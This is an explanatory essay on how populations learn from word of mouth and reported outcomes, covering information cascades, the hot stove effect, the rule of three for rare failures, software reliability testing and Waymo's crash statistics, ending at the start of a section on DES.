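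Reporting bias, a tendency for people to pass on some outcomes more often than others, can even help. Suppose that owners talk about their boiler only if it has worked all winter. Every report is then equally positive, so newcomers who know about the bias don't take the praise as evidence of quality, but they can still learn from which boiler they hear about. If owners of the better boiler speak up 80 percent of the time and owners of the worse one 40 percent, then in an evenly split town two thirds of the reports come from owners of the better boiler. Newcomers who copy the first owner they hear from therefore do better, on average, than the town as a whole. If each generation completely replaced the one before, copying alone would raise the better boiler's share from 50 percent to 67, 80 and then 89 percent.

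Theorem 7 shows that if people hear about the better option more often than its share of users would suggest, the population reaches the efficient outcome from any starting point, even if nobody knows how the early shares came about. The proof needs only one informant per person. But the advantage depends on how much more often the worse option silences its users. For the rare harm, 99.99 percent of the good option's users would speak up, compared with 99.9 percent of the bad option's, so copying would take about 770 generations to double the odds of having the good one.

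The guarantee no longer holds if unhappy users talk more. Banerjee and Fudenberg quote a marketing author's claim that a satisfied customer tells three people and a dissatisfied one tells ten. At those rates, the average owner of the worse boiler tells 7.2 people and the average owner of the better one tells 4.4. Newcomers who copied the first person they heard from would do worse than the existing households, and a correct consensus might not last. Listeners who know about the bias can still learn from complaints, but the average can now fall from one generation to the next.

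### Learning from fixed neighbours

In Banerjee and Fudenberg's model, newcomers ask a few people at random, but most people learn from the same friends and colleagues for years. *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) models people who choose repeatedly, remember their own results and see the results of a fixed set of neighbours. If chains of neighbours connect everyone, they all receive the same payoff in the long run, because nobody keeps using an option forever while seeing a neighbour do better with another.

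That shared payoff may not be the best available. The working-paper version of *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal, 1996) gives an example with infinitely many people in a line. Each person sees the results of the people on either side and of five others whom everyone watches, the "Royal Family". An old method works half the time. A new one works either more or less often than that, say two thirds or one third of the time, and the true rate is two thirds. Everyone begins between 50 and 80 percent confident that the new method is better, so everyone tries it.

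With probability 1/243, all five royals fail on their first attempt. Each observer then sees five failures and, at most, three local successes. Each failure halves the odds that the new method is better, and each success doubles them, so the odds fall to a quarter of their initial value or less, which is enough to make even the most confident person give up. Everyone returns to the old method at once, even though infinitely many people have tried the better one and most of them succeeded. Using the old method reveals nothing about the new one, so they never switch back.

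The Royal Family does harm because it gives everybody the same sample. Without it, the same population would learn that the new method is better, because some people along the line would have good enough early luck to keep using it, and their neighbours would learn from them. Bala and Goyal prove that, if enough people start out sufficiently optimistic, the chance of a wrong outcome shrinks exponentially with the number of these optimists whose neighbourhoods are small and don't overlap.

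Unlike the newcomers in the boiler town, these people learn only from the results of their neighbours' choices, not from the choices themselves. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) examines the opposite case, in which people see some earlier choices but not the results. If the strength of private signals is limited, people in most networks then fail to reach the right choice.

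### How long it takes

Banerjee and Fudenberg prove where the population ends up but not how long that takes. Bikhchandani and colleagues list the speed of learning among the questions for the field as a whole, and it varies enormously between cases that satisfy the same theorem.

Suppose a tenth of the households move away each year and 75 percent of the town already has the better boiler. With two informants each, the share y of households with the better boiler grows by approximately γdy(1 − y) each year, where d is the difference between the two failure rates. The table shows how long it takes to reach 99 percent, and the share at which learning from a single informant would stop.

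| Failure rates of the better and worse option | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Share with the better option when learning stops (N = 1) | Years from 75% to 99% (N = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 3 | 75% | about 86 |
| 20% and 22% | 1.1 | 52% | about 1,750 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 10 | 91% | about 39,000 |

The rare harm has the highest stopping point with one informant, because a single injury is such strong evidence. With two informants, the rare harm takes by far the longest, because hardly anyone has an injury to report. Both calculations assume that the boilers stay on the market, unchanged, for as long as it takes.

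A third informant shortens the wait to 42 years or less in all three cases. When 75 percent of households have the better option, the majority of three informants has it 84 percent of the time, so newcomers who follow the majority can do better than the existing population without hearing of any failures. For the rare harm, nearly all the progress would then come from the better option's popularity rather than from reported injuries. Learning from popularity works only if newcomers know that most of the town has chosen correctly. If early buyers might have been responding to a discount, the majority could reflect only that discount.

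## Why can a wrong choice persist even when its results are reported?

In Banerjee and Fudenberg's town, both boilers always have some owners, so a newcomer may hear about either. But an option that nobody uses produces no results to report. *Taking the Road Less Traveled* (Cao and Hirshleifer, 2002) studies this problem on a street like the one where Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan chose in turn, except that everyone also sees how all the earlier choices turned out. The residents can still settle on the worse option forever. The published version, *Taking the road less traveled by* (Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, 2011), reaches the same conclusion.

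### The option nobody tries

In the simplest example, an old option always pays 1, and an untried one pays either 0 to everybody or 2 to everybody. Suppose the old option is a gas boiler and the new one is a heat pump, which may or may not suit the houses on the street. Each household asks a different installer, and installers are right two times out of three. At the start, there is a 40 percent chance that heat pumps suit the street. (These probabilities are invented.)

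A heat pump is therefore worth 0.8 on average before anyone asks an installer, and 1.14 after one recommendation. If the first installer recommends a heat pump, the first household buys one, and the whole street learns from its result whether a heat pump is the better choice.

If the first installer advises against a heat pump, the household buys a gas boiler. The second household can infer that advice. Even if its own installer recommends a heat pump, the two opinions cancel, the expected value returns to 0.8, and it buys gas too. This starts a cascade in which every later household also buys gas. Each gas boiler turns out to be worth 1, as expected, so the results provide no information about heat pumps. If heat pumps suit the street, there is a one in three chance that nobody will ever find out.

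A second household with a recommendation would lose 0.2 on average by trying a heat pump, while each later household would gain 0.4 on average from knowing the result. The trial would be worthwhile even if only one later household learned from it, but the household that takes the loss doesn't receive the gain.

The results in this example involve no luck, so one successful heat pump would convert everyone who came later. Cao and Hirshleifer's Proposition 1 covers the more realistic case in which a good option sometimes fails and a bad one sometimes works. It assumes that everyone sees all earlier choices and results, and that the options would not be equally good if people knew the truth about both. Then:

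- the probability that a cascade eventually starts approaches one as more people choose;
- the cascade can be on the worse option;
- a cascade on the worse option can last forever;
- when results involve luck, a cascade can also break without any outside news, after enough bad results.

Their numerical example has two projects, Y and Z. Y succeeds 80 percent of the time if it is good and 20 percent if it is bad, while Z succeeds 70 percent of the time if it is good and 30 percent if it is bad. Each project is as likely to be good as bad. Each person gets a private signal about each project, which is right 80 percent of the time for Y and 60 percent for Z.

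Suppose both projects are good, so Y is the right choice. The first person gets a misleading signal about Y, chooses Z, and succeeds. Even if the second person gets an encouraging signal about Y, it only cancels out the first person's, so she expects Y to succeed half the time. She expects Z to succeed 54 percent of the time even if her signal about Z is discouraging. She therefore chooses Z regardless of her signals, which starts a cascade.

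It continues as long as Z's successes outnumber its failures. Z's true success rate is 70 percent, so the chance that its lead never disappears is 4/7, or 57 percent. Multiplying this by the chance of the misleading signal (20 percent) and of the first success (70 percent) gives 8 percent. These last two steps are calculated here, not taken from the paper. So in at least 8 percent of such populations, everyone uses the second-best project forever.

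After a million uses, these people know Z's success rate almost exactly, but they misjudge Y, about which they have only one discouraging signal. If Z had been bad, its failures would soon have outnumbered its successes and they would have reconsidered. Reported results can therefore expose an option that does worse than people expect the alternative to do, but a second-best option may never do badly enough to make anyone try the alternative.

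Bala and Goyal's Royal Family example also ended with everyone abandoning the better method, but the people in it had no new information about that method. In Cao and Hirshleifer's model, every newcomer brings a signal about both projects. Together these signals would reveal the truth, but in a cascade nobody acts on them. The conclusions of Proposition 1 still hold when reports of results are vague or inaccurate.

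### When seeing results lowers accuracy

Seeing some results can be worse than seeing none. Cao and Hirshleifer show this in their Result 1, using an example in which people see the results of the safer option but not those of the riskier one.

Suppose the risky option pays either 0 or 2.1 and the safe one pays either 0.9 or 1.1, with the two values equally likely for each option. Everyone who chooses the same option gets the same amount. Each person has a signal about the risky option that is right two times out of three, and nobody has a signal about the safe one.

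When people see only others' choices, the risky option looks slightly better at first, with an average of 1.05 compared with 1 for the safe option. One encouraging signal therefore starts a cascade on the risky option, while a cascade on the safe option takes two discouraging signals in a row. If a discouraging signal is followed by an encouraging one, the third person is in the same position as the first. In the long run, the population makes the right choice 71 percent of the time.

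Suppose people can now see what the safe option pays. If the first person has a discouraging signal, chooses the safe option and gets 1.1, even an encouraging signal only brings the second person's estimate of the risky option's payoff back to 1.05. She therefore chooses the safe option too, and so does everyone after her. Everyone's choice then depends on the first person's signal, which is right 67 percent of the time. If the safe option pays 0.9, seeing the payoff changes nothing and accuracy stays at 71 percent.

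| What people can see | How often the population ends up choosing correctly |
|---|---|
| choices only | 71% |
| choices, and results of the safe option | 69% |
| choices, and results of both options | 89% |

The first two rows apply the paper's formulas to these numbers, and the last extends the example. The loss is small, and it depends on people seeing only one option's results. When they can see both, a single trial of the risky option shows which is better, and this benefit far outweighs the harm from earlier cascades. Still, it is common to see mainly one option's results, since people often know much more about how a familiar product performs than about how its replacement does. Cao and Hirshleifer also find that accuracy can improve if people see the safe option's results only after a delay.

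### One shared history

People who see everything can do worse than Banerjee and Fudenberg's newcomers, who each hear from as few as two households. Everyone on Cao and Hirshleifer's street sees the same history, so once it outweighs one person's private signals, it outweighs everybody's. The newcomers' samples are independent, so some of them still meet an owner of each boiler and choose based on what the owners report.

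The town's population is also infinite, and each type of boiler starts with some share of the owners. That share may shrink, but it stays above zero on every date. If nobody had ever installed a heat pump, random sampling would not help, because no sample could include one.

Cao and Hirshleifer report one special case in which people sampled only part of the history and wrong cascades still occurred, usually lasting forever. They leave the general case of random sampling open. They also think cascades could persist if people ask only recent users, since after a long enough run of identical choices, everyone's sample would contain only that choice. In Banerjee and Fudenberg's model, by contrast, newcomers are as likely to hear from someone who chose long ago as from someone who chose recently.

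When nobody has results for the untried option, a wrong choice can persist even if people share some of the reasons for their choices. Suppose everyone sees the earlier choices and also hears the private signal of the person just before them. In Cao and Hirshleifer's example, the options look equally good at first and anyone who is undecided follows their own signal. If the first two signals favor the new option, a cascade on it begins. If the third and fourth people both have discouraging signals, the fourth knows about both, sees that the evidence is evenly balanced, and breaks the cascade. But if the fourth person also chooses the new option, the fifth can infer that at least one of those two signals was encouraging. From then on, two discouraging signals in a row are not enough to break the cascade, and nobody directly knows more than two signals, their own and the previous person's.

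If each person could learn everything their predecessor knows without spending time or effort, the evidence would accumulate and the population would eventually choose correctly. If asking takes any fixed amount of time or effort, however small, someone eventually decides it isn't worth it and copies the previous choice, and everyone afterwards does the same. In one of the paper's examples, the public evidence never becomes stronger than three discouraging signals would make it. Later people would benefit from what an asker learns, but the asker gains only a better decision for themselves. Cao and Hirshleifer suggest that sociable people who enjoy such conversations may therefore be especially valuable to their organisations.

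### Results without the choices behind them

Everyone on these streets knows which option produced each result, but the farmers in Wolitzky's model see only outcomes. Whether large samples help the farmers depends on the kind of innovation.

An outcome-improving innovation, such as an expensive new maize seed, can raise the chance of a good result, often at a higher price. A cost-saving innovation always lowers the chance of a good result but may save enough money to be worth it, like using half a teaspoon of fertiliser per plant instead of a full one. Wolitzky's other examples include going without a vaccine.

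The table gives the share of crops that fail at two stages. The fertiliser figures are Wolitzky's. The seed figures are invented, and in them the traditional seed fails 30 percent of the time.

| Innovation | Is it worth using? | Failures if everybody uses it | Failures if everybody chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| new seed | yes | 10% | 10% |
| new seed | no | 40% | 30% |
| half a teaspoon | yes | 20% | 20% |
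| half a teaspoon | no | 30% | 10% |

Crops fail more often when the seed isn't worth using, both at the start and after everyone has chosen correctly. A failed crop is always evidence against the seed, so farmers who see enough crops can work out whether it is worth using. Wolitzky proves that adoption approaches the efficient outcome as samples grow and time passes.

With fertiliser, the order reverses between the two stages. A failure would have to become evidence for using less fertiliser, and the population can't get from one situation to the other.

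Wolitzky assumes that farmers initially lean towards the innovation, so suppose they all begin with half a teaspoon. If that is too little, they see many failures and some of them go back to a full teaspoon. The failure rate then falls from 30 percent towards the rate they would see if half a teaspoon were enough, which is 20 percent if everybody uses it. As the two rates converge, farmers can learn less from the crops about whether half a teaspoon is enough. Newcomers who can learn nothing from the crops follow their initial leaning and use half a teaspoon, which pushes failures back up. The failure rate therefore never falls below the rate farmers would see if half a teaspoon were enough.

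Let x₁ be the share of farmers using half a teaspoon when it is enough, and x₀ the share when it is too little. The failure rates are equal when

0.1(1 − x₁) + 0.2x₁ = 0.1(1 − x₀) + 0.3x₀,

which simplifies to x₁ = 2x₀. With very large samples, the population ends up close to this line. At best, everyone uses half a teaspoon when they should, and half of them use it when they shouldn't. It could also be 80 and 40 percent, in which case a fifth of the farmers waste fertiliser when half a teaspoon would do. However many crops each farmer sees, learning eliminates at most half of the loss that a completely uninformed population would suffer.

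Wrong choices disappear slowly as people see more outcomes, even when the results are as clear as possible. Suppose the old method never fails, while the cheaper one almost never fails if it is good and almost always fails if it is bad. Newcomers then use the cheaper method only if they see no failures in their sample. If the cheaper method is bad, a quarter of the population still uses it when each person sees 5 outcomes, and 6 percent do when each sees 50. As fewer people use it, failures become rarer, so more newcomers see none and adopt it.

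Wolitzky's reasoning also applies to safety budgets, which he doesn't discuss, if companies can see each other's accidents but not each other's spending. In a hypothetical industry, 1 percent of factories with full inspections have an accident each year. Halving the inspections raises the rate to 2 percent if the cut is acceptable and to 5 percent if it is reckless, and managers initially lean towards cutting. The industry's accident rate is then 2 percent if every factory has made an acceptable cut, but also if a quarter of the factories have made a reckless one and the rest have kept full inspections, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. Managers who saw every accident in the industry still couldn't tell whether the cut was acceptable or reckless.

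They could tell immediately if they knew how many factories had cut inspections. Wolitzky recommends publishing adoption rates for this reason, or giving people a way to run their own tests before choosing. Releasing test results once, at the start, may not help, because it changes only people's initial beliefs. Large samples can also work if people differ in ways others can see. If farmers know their neighbours' soil types, for example, crops on one type can still provide evidence when crops on another no longer do.

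The model may help explain why so few successful innovations save money but give slightly worse results. Wolitzky cites a review of 2,128 cost-effectiveness comparisons in medicine, in which 72 percent of the innovations raised both cost and quality and only 1.6 percent lowered both. He acknowledges many other possible explanations, and the figures can't show whether doctors overlook cheaper treatments or researchers rarely develop them.

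### The hot stove

One person learning alone can also get stuck, because people repeat what has worked and avoid what has hurt them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. Someone who underrates an option stops using it and never learns that they were wrong, whereas someone who overrates it keeps using it and discovers the mistake.

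Suppose a safe option always yields 0 and a risky one yields +1 or −1. A person uses the risky option until her running total falls below zero, then never uses it again.

If the risky option wins 40 percent of the time, she is right to give it up, and does so after five uses on average. If it wins 60 percent of the time, she should keep using it, but there is a two-in-three chance that her total will fall below zero at some point, often on the first try, and she will never return. She therefore corrects a wrong adoption after a few uses but never corrects a wrong rejection. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* describes the result as a bias against risky options when people choose from experience. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who use an option less after bad results but don't abandon it.

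Wrong adoptions end quickly here because a bad option soon produces bad results, but they can last much longer when failures are rare. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point in 999 uses out of 1,000 and loses 2,000 points in the other, for an average loss of about 1 point per use. Of the people who use it 100 times, 90 percent never see it fail and have no reason to stop. A second shortcut fails just as rarely but loses only 500 points, so it gains about half a point per use on average. Only 10 percent of its users see a failure in their first 100 uses and wrongly give it up. For people learning alone over 100 uses, wrongly adopting a shortcut is now more common than wrongly rejecting one, and most people who adopt the bad shortcut are still using it at the end.

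The asymmetry reverses in this way only if the harmful option usually beats the safe one and failures are rare compared with the number of uses each learner sees. Sharing results can undo the reversal. If the whole population keeps one running total and follows the same rule, there is at least an 86 percent chance that it will abandon the harmful shortcut within 2,000 uses, which a large population might reach in a day. But there is a 39 percent chance that the good shortcut fails in its first 500 uses, before its gains can cover the loss. Everyone then gives it up, and nobody produces the results that would change their minds. With separate totals, people who gave up early could learn from neighbours who had better luck.

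## How much does a clean record prove when failures are rare?

Nine in ten of the people who tried the harmful shortcut 100 times never saw it fail. Each of them had a clean record, meaning a run of uses with no reported failure. A clean record is always some evidence of safety, and a likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a new pressure cooker's lid blows off once in 100,000 uses if the valve is sound and once in 1,000 if it is faulty. (These figures are invented, and later calculations without a named source are also worked examples.) The probability of a use without an accident is 0.999 with a faulty valve and 0.99999 with a sound one, so each such use multiplies the odds of a fault by about 0.999. An accident is 100 times as probable with a faulty valve, so it multiplies the odds by 100, and it then takes about 4,650 uses without an accident to bring the odds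 back to where they started.

| Clean uses in a row | Chance of such a run if the valve is faulty | What the odds of a fault are multiplied by | Probability of a fault, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.99 | 49.8% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00005 | 0.005% |

A family that uses a pressure cooker twice a week has about 100 clean uses after a year but has learned almost nothing about the valve.

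Word of mouth adds little if people talk to only a few others. Suppose everyone in a town owns the faulty cooker, and each newcomer hears two reports, each about a single use. Only one newcomer in 500 hears of an accident. The other 499, reasoning correctly from what they heard, lower their estimate of the chance of a fault from 50 percent to 49.95. A newcomer would need to hear 693 reports for an even chance of hearing of an accident.

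### How a rare disaster takes over

These newcomers at least weigh their evidence correctly. Ellison and Fudenberg's gardeners only compared results, and a rule like theirs can lead a whole population to adopt a practice that rarely fails but is disastrous when it does.

Suppose the old practice always pays 0. The harmful shortcut averages about −1, because it loses 2,000 points once in 1,000 uses and gains 1 point in all the others. But when one of its users compares results with a user of the old practice, the shortcut looks better 99.9 percent of the time. With q = 0.999, the word-of-mouth equation for N = 1 becomes

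x' = x + 0.998αx(1−x).

If a tenth of the population reconsiders each round, the shortcut's share grows from 1 percent to 99 percent in about 92 rounds. People may give rare events too much or too little weight, but the shortcut spreads either way because the rule doesn't depend on the size of a loss.

Asking more people helps only partly. A single disaster outweighs up to 1,999 ordinary gains, so anyone who hears of a disaster will usually go back to the old practice. But while the shortcut is rare, even someone who asks many people hears from few who use it, and those few have nearly always avoided disaster. The shortcut therefore spreads from a small start no matter how many people each person asks.

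The number of others each person asks, N, affects how far the shortcut spreads. When almost everybody uses the shortcut, the old practice can recover only if (N+1)(1 − 0.999ᴺ) is greater than 1. The first factor is the number of times people compare the result of someone still using the old practice, and the second is the chance that the N shortcut results it is compared with include a disaster. The product first exceeds 1 at N = 32. If people ask fewer than 32 others, everyone ends up using the shortcut. If they ask 100, about 91 percent still use it in the long run, and if they ask 1,000, about 57 percent do.

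Memory works better, because past disasters still count when few people are using the shortcut. Suppose a village keeps a running total of all the shortcut's results. The total is more likely than not to be negative after 693 uses, and at least 95 percent likely to be negative after about 10,500. If 100 households each use the shortcut once a day, they reach 693 uses in a week and 10,500 in three and a half months. A household that remembered only its own results would need nearly two years to reach 693 uses and 29 years to reach 10,500.

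Schlag's proportional copying also moves the population away from the shortcut, but very slowly when payoffs range over 2,001 points. If a tenth of the population reconsidered each round, the shortcut's share would take about 184,000 rounds to fall from 99 percent to 1 percent.

### The rule of three

A simple formula shows how long a clean record must be to rule out a given failure rate. If each use fails with probability p, the chance that n uses in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance, set

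(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

After n uses without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At this level of confidence, 3,000 uses without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000.

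The numerator depends on the confidence level. It is 0.7 for 50 percent and 4.6 for 99 percent. It also rises with each failure, and at 95 percent confidence it is 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

The probability that the true rate is below a 95 percent limit also depends on what people knew beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent. If inspectors had found the faulty valve in nine out of ten cookers from the same factory, 3,000 clean uses would still leave a 32 percent probability that this cooker had it too.

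The rule also assumes that the uses are independent trials with the same chance of failure, and that somebody notices every failure. A cook who only boils potatoes has not tested what happens when bean skins block the valve, however often she uses the cooker. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, running one input 3,000 times counts as a single trial.

### Software that has to be almost perfect

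Aviation engineers met this problem long before driverless taxis carried passengers. Critical systems on civil airliners are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a complex program was that reliable.

They considered an observer who starts with no information about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for at least another s hours is

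t/(t + s).

After 1,000 clean hours, the program therefore has a 99 percent chance of running another 10 hours without failure, a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. The observer would have to watch a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, before the program had a 50 percent chance of running a billion more.

Observers usually know something about a program before they test it, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this knowledge rarely makes up for too little testing. Someone who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give it even odds of lasting a million only if they almost believed that before the test. A good record with earlier products is also weak support. If a company's development method has met its target ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion of the method should put the chance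 of an eleventh success at 11/12, or 92 percent.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

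Their argument has an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. The exception doesn't cover flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

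Finding and fixing faults makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini used test data from a command and control system to estimate the average time to the next failure after each repair. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

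One response is to rely less on software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

### Driverless cars

Cars are an easier case than airliner software because human drivers set a much lower standard. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they met that standard. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

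A death-free record of that length gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, and therefore drive 8.8 billion miles, to estimate a similar rate to within 20 percent. The same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive that far. Measuring the rate of more common crashes takes much less driving, and a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars matched the human injury rate. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

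Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
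|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Death alone | no separate figure | no separate figure | |

The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is right, Waymo's rate is at least 87 percent lower, even allowing for chance in so small a count.

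These are Waymo's own comparisons, but they use crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data for others to check. Its staff have also published peer-reviewed comparisons using the same methods. The first, by Kusano and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The next covered 56.7 million miles, and the largest reduction it found was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. It also found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Jang also cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, which found that the rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower than for human drivers in the same areas and years.

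Many driverless cars have nobody inside when they crash, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Jang found that this explains about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as crashes that injure someone, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the overall reduction.

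Waymo's fleet has driven 271 million miles. At the 2013 American average, that much driving would result in about three deaths. The distance is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their figure applies only to a record without a single death. Waymo doesn't list deaths separately and says it has not yet driven enough to make a statistically significant comparison.

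One death in 271 million miles would raise the upper limit on the fleet's death rate from about 1.1 to 1.75 per 100 million miles, and the fleet would have to reach 435 million miles to bring that limit back down to the human rate. Even a fleet whose true death rate was a tenth of the human rate would have a 26 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

The human death rate also changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the death-free distance needed to 224 million miles. Neither distance is exactly the right test for Waymo's taxis, because national death rates include freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparisons cover city streets.

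If driverless cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes, it is reasonable to guess that they will also cause 82 percent fewer deaths, but this assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries stays the same. Waymo also reports that in its simulations of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The ratio may still change, because it depends on the mix of crashes, and driverless cars crash in different ways. Jang found that the share of driverless crashes involving a single vehicle was between a fifth and a little over half of the share for human crashes. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, it was between a quarter and a half. In Waymo's data, injuries from crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, but those from rear-end crashes fell by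 only 48 percent. The ratio might also depend on kinds of crash that human drivers never have. Kalra and Paddock gave cyberattacks as an example.

### What an update does to the record

The 271 million miles come from several versions of Waymo's software and hardware. Waymo pools them because smaller samples would give less certain results, and points out that researchers often group several manufacturers' systems in studies of safety technology. The pooled results also depend most on recent miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) put the total at 127 million through September 2025, so the fleet drove more than half of the 271 million miles in the following nine months.

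Pooling shows how safe the service has been overall, but it is weaker evidence about the software that is driving today. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make a safety-critical program. They think the only way to become confident in the repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

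Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an update introduces a fault that kills someone once in 10 million miles. Only miles driven since the update can lower the odds of this fault, because it didn't exist during the earlier 271 million. At about 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo reported when its total was 170 million, a month of clean driving would cut the odds to about 18 percent of their starting value. If the company updated the software every month, each new version would bring its own 1 percent chance of such a fault before clean driving had ruled out one from the previous version.

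At the other extreme, an observer could ignore every mile driven by earlier versions. After three months on the road, a version would have about 52 million miles. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its death rate at 5.8 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. The right limit lies somewhere between this one and the pooled one, depending on how much the update changed. Nearly all the earlier miles still count if the update altered only the screen that passengers see, but fewer do if it replaced the part that recognises pedestrians. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so an observer has to judge how much of the old record to keep. Waymo says that it tests each new release against its own acceptance criteria before deploying it. Those tests are separate evidence, and they have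 to make up for the earlier miles that no longer count.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when a system moves to new surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Waymo's present cities get little snow, for example, so its clean record there is poor evidence of how safely it would drive in a Chicago winter.

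### When failures come together

The rule of three also assumes that the result of each use is independent of the others. Software often breaks this assumption, because every copy contains the same mistakes.

Different programs can also fail together. Engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write versions of the same program, then use the majority answer. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, at least two would fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail on the same input.

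A long test may not reveal that versions of a program fail together more often than they would if they were independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is once in 10 million hours, engineers could test the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. They would then think the system about 1,000 times more reliable than it was.

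In a fleet of identical cars, the number of trials depends on whether a failure affects one car or all of them. Suppose 1,000 driverless taxis work every day for a year without an accident, which makes 365,000 days of driving. For a burst tyre, which affects one car at a time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 120,000 per car per day. But a fault in a shared map or an overnight update would affect all the cars on the same day. For such a failure there have been only 365 trials, and the upper limit is 3/365 per day, so the clean year can't rule out a rate of three fleet-wide failures a year. Asking more passengers about that year wouldn't lower the limit, because it wouldn't add any days to the record.

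A fleet with a high death rate can still have a clean record if its failures are correlated. Suppose two fleets each average one death per 100 million miles. In the first, people die one at a time in unrelated crashes. In the second, all the deaths come from a shared fault that kills 50 people at once, once every 5 billion miles on average. The first fleet has a 6 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and the second has a 95 percent chance.

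## What happens when harm appears years after the choice?

A faulty pressure cooker injures people while they are cooking, so a year without an accident is evidence of how safe it was that year. When a harm takes years to appear, a product can have a clean record because too little time has passed for the harm to show. The drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) had a clean record of this kind for about 25 years.

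### Healthy newborns

Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. In *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*, Herbst (2015) cites an estimate that 2 to 4 million women in the United States took it while pregnant, and recalls that the newborns at first showed no abnormalities.

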